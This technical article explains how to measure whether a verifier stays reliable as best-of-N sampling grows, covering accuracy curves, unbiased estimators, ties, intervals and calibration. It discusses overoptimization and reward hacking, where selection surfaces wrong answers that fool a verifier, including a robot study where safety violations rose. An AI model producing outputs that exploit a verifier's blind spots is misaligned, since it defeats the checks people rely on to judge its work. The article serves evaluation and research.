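# Measuring how well a verifier holds up as the number of samples grows

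## Best-of-N selection and why a verifier's errors matter more as N grows

Best-of-N selection is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model, called the generator, writes N candidate answers to the same prompt. A second component, called the verifier, scores each candidate, and the program returns the one with the highest score. For code, unit tests can serve as the verifier. For other tasks, developers use a second language model as a judge, a checker trained on solutions marked right or wrong, or a reward model, which is a network trained, usually on human preferences, to score the quality of an answer.

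A verifier that picks well among 4 candidates may pick badly among 1,000, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the verifier mistakenly scores highly. A single accuracy figure cannot show whether this happens.

### One problem, many solutions

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) includes an example of such a mistake. The task is to find the total price of three jewels. The diamond jewel costs $2,000, the gold one costs 4/5 as much, and the silver one costs $400 less than the gold one. The gold jewel therefore costs $1,600 and the silver one $1,200, for a total of $4,800. The verifier accepted a generated solution that subtracted the $400 from the price of the diamond jewel instead of the gold one, which made the silver jewel $1,600 and the total $5,200. The solution's other steps are sound, and it reads well.

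A false positive is a wrong candidate that the verifier accepts or scores highly. Whether a candidate counts as wrong depends on the gold label, a judgment that does not come from the verifier. Here the gold label comes from comparing the final number with 4,800. Gold labels are also imperfect. In another of the printed examples, about two sisters buying beads, the final answer matched the reference although the written explanation was wrong. The verifier gave that solution a low score, which counts as an error under the gold label but seems reasonable to a reader. Cobbe and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so they illustrate the kinds of error but not how common each kind is.

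Suppose the generator solves the jewel problem with probability p on each attempt. The chance that at least one of N independent attempts is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is the coverage, and it is also the accuracy of a perfect verifier, which picks a correct candidate whenever there is one.

### Two effects of a larger N

Raising N makes the pool more likely to contain a correct solution, but also more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier overrates. In an invented example, the generator solves the problem in 20% of its attempts, and one attempt in 1,000 contains a plausible slip, like the misplaced $400, that the verifier scores above every correct solution. All other wrong solutions score below every correct one. The returned answer is then correct exactly when the pool holds at least one correct solution and no overrated one. The probability of this is 0.999^N − 0.799^N.

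| N | Coverage | Chance that the pool holds an overrated wrong answer | Accuracy of the returned answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.1% | 20% |
| 4 | 59.0% | 0.4% | 58.8% |
| 24 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 97.2% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% | 36.8% |

Every row uses the same verifier. Its flaw makes selection a fifth of a percentage point worse than with a perfect verifier at N = 4, a difference few experiments would detect, and 63 points worse at N = 1,000. The verifier is excellent by most ordinary standards, since it would score a random correct solution above a random wrong one about 99.9% of the time.

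Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proved a general version of the first half of this pattern for verifiers that accept or reject each candidate, when the system returns a random accepted one. Compared with a verifier that misses the same correct answers but never accepts a wrong one, false positives lower the success rate by at most N times the average false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong candidates that the verifier accepts. With a rate of 1%, the loss at N = 4 cannot exceed 4 percentage points. At N = 1,000 the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the loss.

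Real problems also differ in difficulty, which the table ignores. Iyengar found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. On those problems, a larger N adds almost only wrong candidates. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) argues that if the number of good candidates stays fixed, adding a bad one may displace a good winner but can never turn a bad outcome into a good one. So on a hard enough prompt, the risk of returning an unacceptable answer that the verifier accepts goes up with N.

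Human grading links false positives to problem difficulty, though in the related setting of collecting training data. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected verified maths solutions and asked human experts to re-grade a random sample. The share of accepted solutions that were false positives was 28% on problems where the first accepted solution appeared within 2 attempts, 35% where it took 3 or 4, and 49% where it took 5 to 8. Because the experiment grouped problems by the number of attempts needed, it does not show what happens to one problem as N rises, but it does suggest that the successes a larger budget adds are less trustworthy than the early ones.

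### Why taking the maximum finds the errors

A verifier's score for a candidate reflects the candidate's true quality plus some error. Selecting the highest-scoring candidate therefore favours large positive errors as much as high quality. Differences in quality usually determine which is chosen from a few candidates, but as N grows, the top scores become more extreme, and the result depends on whether correct or wrong candidates produce more of them.

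Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked this out for scores that follow bell curves. Give correct candidates a mean score μ_c and a standard deviation σ_c, and wrong candidates μ_w and σ_w. The highest of n draws from a bell curve lies at roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). The means stay put as n grows while the second term keeps growing, so the group with the wider spread eventually has the highest score, even if its mean is lower. If correct candidates have the higher mean and wrong candidates the wider spread, the two maxima draw level near

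n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

This crossover is rough and doesn't exactly match the point where accuracy peaks. It is very sensitive to the standard deviations. With a gap of 1 between the means, a difference of 0.3 between the standard deviations puts n* near 260, and a difference of 0.4 lowers it to about 23. Those two cases would be hard to tell apart with small samples.

The same study used six reward models to score 10,000 stored answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. Correct answers had a higher mean score across the settings, but wrong answers often had a larger variance, a combination that leads to a late decline. Accuracy under selection often rose more slowly than coverage, and in some cases it levelled off or fell.

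Even random errors in a verifier can do more damage as N grows. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) took a correct grader for school maths and flipped some of its verdicts at random. A one-billion-parameter model wrote 32 solutions to each of 512 questions. At N = 1 there was nothing to choose between, so accuracy was 20.9% regardless of the grader's errors. With an intact grader, best-of-32 reached 77.2%, equal to the coverage (the share of questions with at least one correct solution). Flipping 10% of the verdicts lowered best-of-32 accuracy by 24 points to 53.1%, and flipping 30% lowered it to 28.7%.

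Hou attributes the loss to near-ties at the top of the ranking, but for pass-or-fail verdicts, counting the accepted solutions is enough to explain it. If 2 of the 32 solutions to a question are correct, a grader with 10% of its verdicts flipped accepts on average 1.8 of the correct solutions and 3 of the 30 wrong ones, so a random pick among the accepted solutions is wrong more often than right. Hou also used the same noisy grader as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the 10% error rate did no measurable harm. Unlike selection, which depends on one candidate, training averages over many verdicts. The study is small, with one author and two training runs per condition, and the grader's errors are random by design.

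Real verifiers tend to err on the same answers. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, fooled at least six of eight language-model judges, so adding another judge often repeats the mistake. Rejecting correct solutions matters less as N grows. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) points out that when there are many candidates, a verifier can reject some correct solutions as long as the ones it accepts are reliably right.

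### The 2021 demonstration on GSM8K

The jewel problem comes from work by Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, which was also an early demonstration of the decline. They built GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school maths problems that each take between 2 and 8 steps of basic arithmetic, and kept about 1,000 for testing. They used GPT-3 models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

The researchers first trained a generator on the problems for only two passes through the data, because longer training made its solutions less varied and lowered coverage at 100 attempts. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers labelled each solution by its final answer alone. The verifier, a separate model normally of the same size, learned from those labels to output the probability that a solution is correct. It made this prediction after every token, the small unit of text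 that a language model processes, so it was also trained to judge partial solutions.

At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to each new problem and the system returned the one with the highest verifier score. The 6-billion-parameter system slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, a gain the researchers compared to a thirtyfold increase in model size. OpenAI also reported in its announcement that a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on a test from the dataset, while the system scored 55% on the same problems.

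They then varied the number of solutions sampled per test problem, using the same 6-billion-parameter verifier trained on 100 solutions per problem. Accuracy rose until about 400 solutions and fell beyond that. They attributed the fall to "the risk of finding adversarial solutions that fool the verifier", which eventually outweighs the benefits of search. The selection step did the searching while the generator sampled as before, so "adversarial" doesn't imply that the generator intended to fool the verifier. For their other experiments they used 100 solutions per test problem, which captured most of the benefit with modest compute.

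They also tried letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer. With 100 solutions, it worked best to let the top 3 to 5 vote, and with 3,200, roughly the top 30. Voting beat choosing the single top scorer, which fits their explanation, since one overrated solution can rank first but cannot easily outvote 29 others.

The models are long out of date, and the figure of 400 applies to one verifier, one generator and one dataset, but the shape of the curve has lasted. Researchers call it overoptimization when the verifier's score keeps rising with more selection while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton later measured this effect systematically for reward models, and Yano and colleagues call the same pattern reward hacking. The winning score gives no warning of the decline, because adding candidates to a pool can only raise the highest score or leave it unchanged. The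 full set of scores can give some warning. Yano and colleagues fit two bell curves to the scores for a prompt, without gold labels, and treat the lower-scoring group as the wrong answers. Their rule stops sampling once that group has the wider spread and the pool has reached the estimated n*. With a reward model especially prone to the decline, the rule beat ordinary best-of-N on the datasets where the decline occurred. The rule estimates the risk of a decline by assuming which group is wrong, but measuring the decline itself still requires gold labels.

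In a milder and more familiar failure, extra samples do no harm but stop improving accuracy. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, found that majority voting and selection by a reward model stopped improving at around 100 samples, while coverage kept rising past 95%. Iyengar's figures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH show how wide the gap can become, with majority voting staying near 43% as coverage reaches 98%.

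### What "robust up to N" has to mean

Verifiers are usually judged at one setting, for instance by the accuracy of their choices at N = 16 or the share of pairs they order correctly. Robustness concerns how their choices change as N changes, and the better verifier at one N can be the worse one at another. For example, the invented verifier in the table could have a rival that finds a correct solution in 90% of the pools that contain one, whatever the size of the pool. The rival would choose a correct solution less often at N = 4 (53% against 59%) but far more often at N = 1,000 (90% against 37%). Someone who compared the two only at N = 4 would therefore choose the wrong verifier for a system that draws 1,000 candidates.

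Yano and colleagues' theory explains why a test at small N can be badly misleading. Whether accuracy rises from N = 1 to N = 2 depends only on how often a correct candidate outscores a wrong one, while accuracy at very large N depends on the extreme scores. The initial change doesn't determine the eventual result, so accuracy can rise and later collapse, or dip before it improves.

Random spot checks have the same weakness. If one candidate in 1,000 is dangerously overrated, an audit of 200 random candidates will include no such candidate 82% of the time. To show that a verifier is robust up to N = 1,000, evaluators therefore need gold labels for the answers it would select at several pool sizes up to 1,000, with candidates from the generator that the system will use. They also have to state which standard of robustness they are applying. A weak standard requires only that accuracy not fall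 before the stated N, so a verifier whose accuracy levels off at 43% passes. The same verifier fails a stronger standard that also requires accuracy to stay close to coverage.

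## True accuracy as a function of N

The true-accuracy curve shows how often best-of-N returns a correct answer at each value of N. For one prompt, its height at N is the probability that the highest-scoring of N new candidates is correct by the gold label. Evaluators average these probabilities over many prompts. They usually put N on a logarithmic axis because each doubling takes as many new samples as all the earlier ones combined.

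The verifier's scores decide which candidate wins, but they must not be used to calculate the accuracy plotted on the vertical axis. A judge model can give the same answer a different score each time it runs, so a candidate may win partly because of a lucky score. Shah and Li (2026) warn in *Holdout Best-of-N* that reusing those scores to evaluate the winner can overstate its expected reward. With ten stored scores per candidate, for example, their proof allows an exactly unbiased estimate only for a selection rule that uses nine or fewer.

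### The shapes a curve can take

Every curve starts at the generator's own accuracy. From there it can rise, stay flat, climb to a peak and then fall, or fall from the start. Yano and colleagues add a U shape, in which accuracy dips before it improves.

Accuracy rises from N = 1 to N = 2 exactly when the verifier's rank accuracy is above one half. Rank accuracy, a, is the share of correct-wrong pairs in which the verifier scores the correct candidate higher. Let p be the probability that a candidate is correct. Best-of-2 succeeds if both candidates are correct, which has probability p², or if exactly one is correct and the verifier ranks it first, which has probability 2p(1 − p)a. Subtracting p, the accuracy at N = 1, leaves a change of p(1 − p)(2a − 1). With p = 0.2 and a = 0.9, the second candidate adds 12.8 percentage points.

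The classic example is the GSM8K curve from Cobbe and colleagues, which peaks near 400 samples. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same rise and fall for ordinary best-of-N on that dataset. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) computed curves for 13 reward models on five public tasks, with 32 stored answers per prompt. The six most worrying cases all came from MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems.

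| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Peak N | Drop from the peak to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 points |

The two reward models with a rank accuracy above one half peak at N = 2, and the four below one half do best at N = 1, where the system doesn't use them. The formula applies to a single prompt, so averages over about 500 prompts need not follow it, but all six averages do. Of the 65 combinations of reward model and task in this collection, only Eurus on MBPP+ had a rise followed by a fall that the researchers could distinguish from noise.

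### Summary numbers and comparison lines

Four numbers summarise a curve of accuracy against N. The peak N is the pool size with the highest accuracy, and the drop is the accuracy at the peak minus the accuracy at the largest N tested. At a given N, the gain over a random pick is the curve's accuracy minus the accuracy of a random pick, and the gap to coverage is coverage minus the curve's accuracy.

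The random-pick line is flat at the accuracy for N = 1, because a candidate picked at random from N samples is as likely to be correct as a single sample. If the curve falls below this line, drawing one sample without the verifier would be more accurate and take less compute.

Coverage, the accuracy of a perfect verifier, is the upper line. It also credits the generator with right answers reached by faulty reasoning. *Large Language Monkeys* checked for this by grading the reasoning in 105 GSM8K solutions that had counted as correct, and found it sound in over 90% of them.

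Majority vote, which returns the most common final answer and needs no verifier, gives a line that usually lies between the other two. As N grows, the most common answer to each problem stops changing, so the line levels off at the share of problems on which the generator's most frequent answer is right. A verifier whose curve stays below this line does worse than a method that takes almost no compute beyond generating the samples. The comparison needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers, so it is hard to apply to essays.

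An experiment with robots shows why evaluators should check these numbers separately for each outcome that matters. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied best-of-N to models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, and deliberately added errors to the verifier. Across 60 cases, raising N from 1 to 75 increased the rate of safe task completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for a perfect verifier. The flawed verifier achieved a little over half of the possible gain. Safety violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1%, only about a fifth of the reduction to 4.5% that a perfect verifier would have achieved.

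### A flat curve under rising coverage

The flat curve in *Large Language Monkeys* comes from an unusually large pool of 10,000 solutions per problem, drawn from two Llama 3 models on 128 GSM8K and 128 MATH problems. The researchers chose final answers in three ways: by majority vote, by the highest score from the reward model ArmoRM, or by a vote weighted by those scores. Accuracy levelled off with all three methods while coverage kept rising.

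For the smaller model on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the selection method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%. That gain is little more than one problem in 128, too small to distinguish a very slow rise from no rise at all. The gap between that method's accuracy and coverage clearly widened, from 42 to 57 points.

The start of the plateau is less certain. It is given as beyond several hundred samples in the abstract, around 100 in the main text, and before 100 in a figure caption. Plateaus have no natural starting point, so evaluators who want to compare them need a rule, such as the smallest N whose accuracy is within one percentage point of the maximum.

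A reward model could in principle pick out a rare correct solution that a majority vote misses, but it would have to score that solution above thousands of wrong ones. The models date from 2024, so the figures are out of date. Even so, ArmoRM's curve flattened early despite its high score on the reasoning section of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

### Three meanings of "robust"

Calling a verifier robust up to some N could mean that accuracy is still rising at that N, that it has never fallen below that of a random pick, or that it stays close to coverage. A verifier can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

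ArmoRM's accuracy on MATH stays well above Iyengar's 27% for a random pick but ends far below coverage. The hypothetical verifier that overrates one candidate in 1,000 is still within 10 points of coverage at N = 100, but its accuracy is already falling. A verifier with a U-shaped curve is worse than a random pick at N = 2 but can end close to coverage, with its accuracy still rising.

The right standard depends on who sets N. A developer who can choose N after testing can stop at the peak, so a drop in accuracy at larger N does little harm. If customers choose N, the developer needs accuracy to hold up at every value on offer. How close accuracy comes to coverage matters most to someone deciding whether to improve the verifier or the generator, because a wide gap means the generator already produces correct answers that the verifier fails to select.

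### When more samples erase a verifier's advantage

Accuracy may rise with N just because there are more samples, so a rising curve doesn't prove that the verifier is helping. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) reports a case in which the verifier went from helping to hurting while results kept improving.

The verifier acts during generation rather than at the end. In step-level beam search, the generator proposes the next step for several partial solutions, the verifier scores the results, and the search keeps only the b best partial solutions for the following step. It ends with b complete solutions. Repeated sampling, the method it is compared with, generates complete solutions independently and uses no verifier.

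The researchers compared the two methods at equal numbers of complete solutions, from 1 to 32. They measured coverage, whereas a best-of-N curve shows the accuracy of one selected answer. The search also generated eight candidate steps for each one it kept, so it generated far more than repeated sampling did for the same number of complete solutions. A comparison at equal compute would have favoured repeated sampling more.

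The tests used two 7-billion-parameter generators, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, with two types of verifier. An outcome value model estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer, and a process reward model judges whether each step is correct. On GSM8K, search with a process reward model led repeated sampling by over 20 points at one complete solution, but it was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with an outcome value model at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

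The reversal was generally worse on harder problems. With DeepSeekMath and an outcome value model at 32 solutions, the deficit grew from 3.1 points on the easiest of the five MATH levels to 23.9 on the hardest. It reached 32.8 points when the training data excluded the hardest level.

They traced most failures to the verifier. In searches that kept 8 of 64 partial solutions at each step, 77% to 89% of failures happened because the verifier discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. When they still kept 8 but chose them from more candidates, which is closer to raising N in best-of-N, coverage did not improve and sometimes fell. On MATH, a viable partial solution was more likely to survive when they chose almost at random instead of strictly by the verifier's ranking.

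### Computing the whole curve from one pool

To measure a curve up to N = K, evaluators can generate K candidates per prompt once, store them as a candidate pool, and collect a verifier score and a gold label for each. They then sort each prompt's candidates from the lowest score to the highest. Write c_j for the gold label at rank j, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The estimate that Gui and colleagues use for the accuracy at N is

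Σ c_j · C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N), summed over j from N to K,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) explains the weights by counting. Suppose the system draws N of the K stored candidates at random, without putting any back. The candidate at rank j wins exactly when the draw includes it and takes the other N − 1 from the j − 1 candidates below it. There are C(j − 1, N − 1) such draws out of C(K, N) in total.

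A pool of five candidates, ordered from lowest to highest verifier score, might have gold labels 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. The generator is right 40% of the time, but the candidate the verifier scores highest is wrong.

| N | Weight of rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 (correct) | Rank 4 (correct) | Rank 5 | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
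| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Accuracy peaks at N = 2 and falls 50 points by N = 5. At N = 3 it is no better than a random pick and is 50 points below coverage. Swapping the correct and wrong labels gives the curve 0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1, which is an example of the U shape.

The coverage column is computed from the same pool. If M of the K candidates are correct, coverage at N is 1 − C(K − M, N) / C(K, N), because the fraction is the chance that a draw of N candidates misses all M correct ones. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the coverage and accuracy formulas agree when the score used for ranking is the pass-or-fail truth. To test the software, a programmer can replace each gold label with its rank j and check that the accuracy formula returns N(K + 1)/(N + 1), which is 4 for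 N = 2 and K = 5.

The estimate is unbiased for every N up to K, since any N candidates from the pool are a fair sample of what the generator would produce. It also averages over every possible draw. With K = 256 and N = 16 there are about 10^25 draws, and sampling a few hundred of them at random instead only adds noise. *Large Language Monkeys* averaged over 100 random subsets at each N. With 128 problems, that alone can add an error with a standard deviation of up to about 0.4 points, which is not negligible compared with a rise of 0.91. Random subsets are still a reasonable choice for majority voting, which the rank formula doesn't cover.

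Redrawing with replacement is worse because it introduces a bias. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compares the two approaches for estimating an expected maximum and shows that drawing with replacement puts too much weight on low-ranked items. A draw of five from the pool above would often contain duplicates and miss the overrated wrong answer. The estimated curve would be 0.40, 0.48, 0.45, 0.38, 0.32, and the drop would shrink from 50 points to 16. When a verifier ranks wrong answers at the top, this bias hides much of the drop that the test is meant to detect.

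### Ties

Many verifiers give several candidates the same score. In Gui and colleagues' data, for the typical combination of reward model and task, 73% of prompts had at least one tie. If the program breaks ties by the candidates' order in the file, the curve depends on that arbitrary order.

Suppose the top two candidates in the example have equal scores, and only one of them is correct. At N = 5, the estimate is 1 or 0 depending on which one the program happens to rank first. To avoid this, each tied candidate can be given the average gold label of its group, here 0.5, which equals the expected result of breaking ties at random. The curve becomes 0.4, 0.55, 0.55, 0.5, 0.5. When a verifier can only accept or reject, almost every candidate is in a tie, so how ties are handled determines much of the curve.

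### How certain the curve is

Candidates for the same prompt share its difficulty, so they are not independent evidence. In one experiment, Gui and colleagues had 128,000 gold labels, but these came from only 500 MATH-500 problems with 256 answers each, so they used a bootstrap over whole prompts. This means drawing 500 prompts at random with replacement, keeping all the candidates for each, recomputing the curve, and repeating the process many times. The spread of the recomputed curves shows how much the result depends on which problems happened to be in the test. To compare two values of N, evaluators should take the difference within each recomputed curve, because much of the variation in problem difficulty then cancels out.

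The peak needs more care because evaluators choose it after seeing the data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves that the highest of several independent, equally distributed noisy estimates is on average too high. Suppose true accuracy is the same at nine values of N from 1 to 256, and each estimate has an independent error of about one point. The highest estimate will on average exceed the one at N = 256 by about 1.5 points, so accuracy will appear to drop. Estimates from a shared pool have correlated errors, which reduces the bias but does not remove it.

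A simultaneous interval corrects for this. The method simulates the largest standardised error among all the differences that could have been chosen, and widens every interval to allow for it. The interval for the drop is then valid wherever the peak turns out to be.

After the correction, only one of the 16 curves in Gui and colleagues' maths experiments showed a clear decline. Thirteen of the curves, which were measured up to N = 256, peaked before the end, but for 12 of them the drop was about one point or less and its interval included zero. The exception was the Tulu-3 8B reward model on MATH-500 when given only the answer without the problem. Its accuracy peaked at N = 4 and then fell by 6.0 points, with an interval from 3.2 to 8.8.

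The peak's position is equally unreliable when the curve is nearly flat. When the same reward model was given the problem as well as the answer, an exact calculation put the peak at N = 68, while estimates from smoothed versions of the data ranged from 6 to 45. When the model was given only the answer, every method put the peak at 3 or 4. The peak N is therefore informative only when accuracy clearly drops after it.

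Noise from the choice of candidates also grows as N approaches the pool size K. At N = K, the estimate for each prompt depends only on the top-ranked candidate's gold label. At N = K/2, the top candidate gets half the weight, the next about a quarter and the one after that about an eighth, which is roughly as informative as three equally weighted labels. At N = K/4, the equivalent is about seven. A pool of 256 is therefore better than a pool of 64 for estimating accuracy at N = 64. A larger pool doesn't remove the need for more prompts, though. With 500 prompts and an accuracy near 50% at N = K, the standard error is about 2.2 points.

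### Averages that hide opposite movements

Average accuracy can stay level while accuracy on individual problems changes a great deal. In Yano and colleagues' theory, accuracy on a single problem almost always tends towards 0 or 1 as N grows. A plateau at 41% could then mean that selection is nearly certain to succeed on 41% of the problems and to fail on the rest. Under other assumptions about the verifier's errors, accuracy on a single problem can level off between 0 and 1, so a flat average alone is not enough to tell which explanation applies.

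In the robot experiment, average safe completion across the 60 cases rose by 3.2 points, but one group of human-safety tasks got worse under one type of verifier error. Its safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The researchers picked this group because it showed the effect strongly, so the size of the effect is not typical. Still, it shows that the average can improve while the tasks where mistakes matter most become more dangerous.

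Mixing generators can have the same effect. On MBPP+, the Eurus reward model's drop was 5.9 points overall, but 1.1 points on answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 17.8 points on answers from Claude 3 Haiku. A developer who used the overall figure for a system built on Claude 3 Haiku would have underestimated the drop by a factor of three.

Plotting every prompt separately is rarely useful, because with pass-or-fail labels a single prompt's curve is mostly noise at large N. Evaluators can instead group the results, for example by task type, difficulty or generator, and plot a curve for each group. They should choose the groups before looking at the results, because picking the group with the largest drop afterwards exaggerates that drop, just as picking the peak does.

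## Precision among the top-ranked candidates

Because best-of-N returns the top-ranked candidate, a verifier's mistakes matter most near the top of the ranking. Precision among the top k measures these mistakes directly. For each prompt, evaluators take the k candidates with the highest verifier scores and compute the share that are correct by the gold label, then average this share over the prompts. In the earlier pool of five, with gold labels 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 from lowest to highest score, the precision is 0% for k = 1, 50% for k = 2 and 67% for k = 3. At k = 5 it is 40%, which is the generator's accuracy.

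The top four candidates are an eighth of a pool of 32 but a thousandth of a pool of 4,000, so the same k is more selective in a larger pool. Quantiles avoid this problem. A candidate's quantile u is the share of the generator's answers to the same prompt that score below it, so a candidate at u = 0.99 outscores 99% of them. The calibration curve Q(u) gives the expected true accuracy of a candidate at quantile u, averaged over prompts. Q rises with u for a good verifier, but is flat at the base accuracy μ, the average accuracy of a single sample, for one that scores at random.

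Tail excess compares the upper end of this curve with the base accuracy:

tail excess above τ = (average of Q(u) for u between τ and 1) − μ.

This measure is the precision among the top k candidates in a stored pool minus the precision of the whole pool. A positive value means that a candidate picked at random from the top k is more likely to be correct than one picked at random from the whole pool, and a negative value means that it is less likely.

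### From the calibration curve to best-of-N accuracy

Q(u) contains everything needed to calculate the accuracy at any N. Take a candidate at quantile u. Another candidate for the same prompt ranks below it with probability u, so all N − 1 rivals rank below it with probability u^(N−1). Any of the N candidates could be the winner, which multiplies the density by N. The winner's quantile therefore has density N u^(N−1), and a winner at quantile u is correct with probability Q(u). Averaging over all quantiles gives

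accuracy at N = ∫ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du, from u = 0 to u = 1.

Gui and colleagues treat this identity as standard and credit an earlier derivation to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). The rank formula for a stored pool is the finite version of the identity. At N = 1 the weight is flat, so the integral is the average of Q. As N grows, the weight moves towards u = 1. The chance that the winner lies above the 99th percentile is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 1% at N = 1 and 47% at N = 64.

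Suppose a verifier ranks well except at the very top. Below the 99th percentile, Q(u) = 0.1 + 0.8u, so accuracy climbs steadily from 10% to about 89%. Above it, only 5% of candidates are correct. The integral then equals

0.1 · 0.99^N + 0.8 · N/(N + 1) · 0.99^(N+1) + 0.05 · (1 − 0.99^N).

| N | Chance that the winner is in the top 1% | Accuracy without the defect | Accuracy with the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
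| 1 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 49.2% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 74.0% | 70.7% |
| 9 | 8.6% | 82.0% | 74.7% |
| 64 | 47.4% | 88.8% | 48.6% |
| 256 | 92.4% | 89.7% | 11.4% |

Accuracy peaks at N = 9. At N = 64, the system uses 64 times as much compute as a single sample and is slightly less accurate. At N = 256, it is wrong almost nine times in ten, even though 99% of the ranking is correct.

### Why accuracy can fall only if Q falls

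Suppose a system has drawn N candidates and draws one more. The new candidate changes the result only if it outranks the current winner, so a replacement always has a higher quantile. If Q never falls as the quantile rises, the replacement is at least as likely to be correct as the old winner, and accuracy cannot drop. So if accuracy falls as N grows, Q must fall somewhere.

Gui and colleagues express the change in accuracy from N to N + 1 candidates as the sum of all the rises and falls in Q, each weighted by u^N (1 − u), where u is the quantile at which it occurs. This weight is the probability that the extra candidate moves the winner from below u to above it, which requires all N earlier candidates to lie below u (probability u^N) and the new one to lie above it (probability 1 − u). The weight is largest at u = N/(N + 1), so the effect of adding a tenth candidate depends most on how Q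 changes near the 90th percentile, and the effect of adding a 65th depends most on how it changes near the 98.5th.

This explains why the example peaks at 9 candidates. Adding the ninth candidate gains 0.89 percentage points from the steady rise in Q and loses 0.78 points at the cliff. Adding the tenth gains 0.72 points and loses 0.77, so the net effect is a slight loss.

The converse does not hold, because Q can fall over a short stretch without lowering accuracy at any N. Selection averages Q over a range of quantiles, so the accuracy curve can have fewer turns than Q but not more. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls through the highest quantile, accuracy also has a single peak, so once an extra candidate stops helping, no later one will help either.

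The same rule holds exactly for a measured pool. Noise can add false turns to the measured Q, but every turn in the measured accuracy curve has at least one matching turn in Q. Evaluators who see accuracy fall can look at the rank profile to find which part of the ranking causes the drop. If Q has several turns, it helps to look at easy and hard prompts separately, because averaging two groups that peak at different quantiles can produce extra turns.

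### The limit at very large N

The winner's average quantile is N/(N + 1), which approaches 1 as N grows. Accuracy therefore approaches the value of Q at the top of the ranking, and the rest of the curve has less and less effect. In the example, that value is 5%, and accuracy is very close to it by N = 1,000.

Iyengar proved the corresponding result for verifiers with a limited set of scores, when the highest-scoring candidate is selected and ties are broken at random. Accuracy at N is the sum, over the possible scores, of the chance that a score is the highest in the pool times the precision of candidates with that score. As N grows, almost every pool contains a candidate with the top possible score, so accuracy approaches the precision of candidates with that score.

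Suppose a judge grades answers from 1 to 10 and gives a 10 to 5% of the answers to a prompt. A pool of 64 answers will then contain at least one 10 about 96% of the time. If 70% of the answers graded 10 are correct, accuracy on that prompt will be close to 70%, even if 90% of the answers graded 9 are correct. This limit applies to each prompt separately, since the judge may never give a 10 on some prompts. For those prompts, evaluators need the precision of the highest grade it does give.

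With continuous scores, the limit exists only if precision converges as the score approaches its upper end. For pass-or-fail gold labels, that precision depends on how common correct and wrong candidates are at extreme scores. If a score is three times as common among correct candidates as among wrong ones, it triples the odds that a candidate is correct, which raises a base accuracy of 50% to 75%. Even a very high score is evidence against a candidate if it is more common among wrong candidates than correct ones.

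### What rank accuracy, AUROC and calibration miss

Rank accuracy determines only the first step of the accuracy curve, from N = 1 to N = 2. If every prompt has the Q in the example, the defect lowers rank accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.0%, but it lowers accuracy at N = 256 by 78 points.

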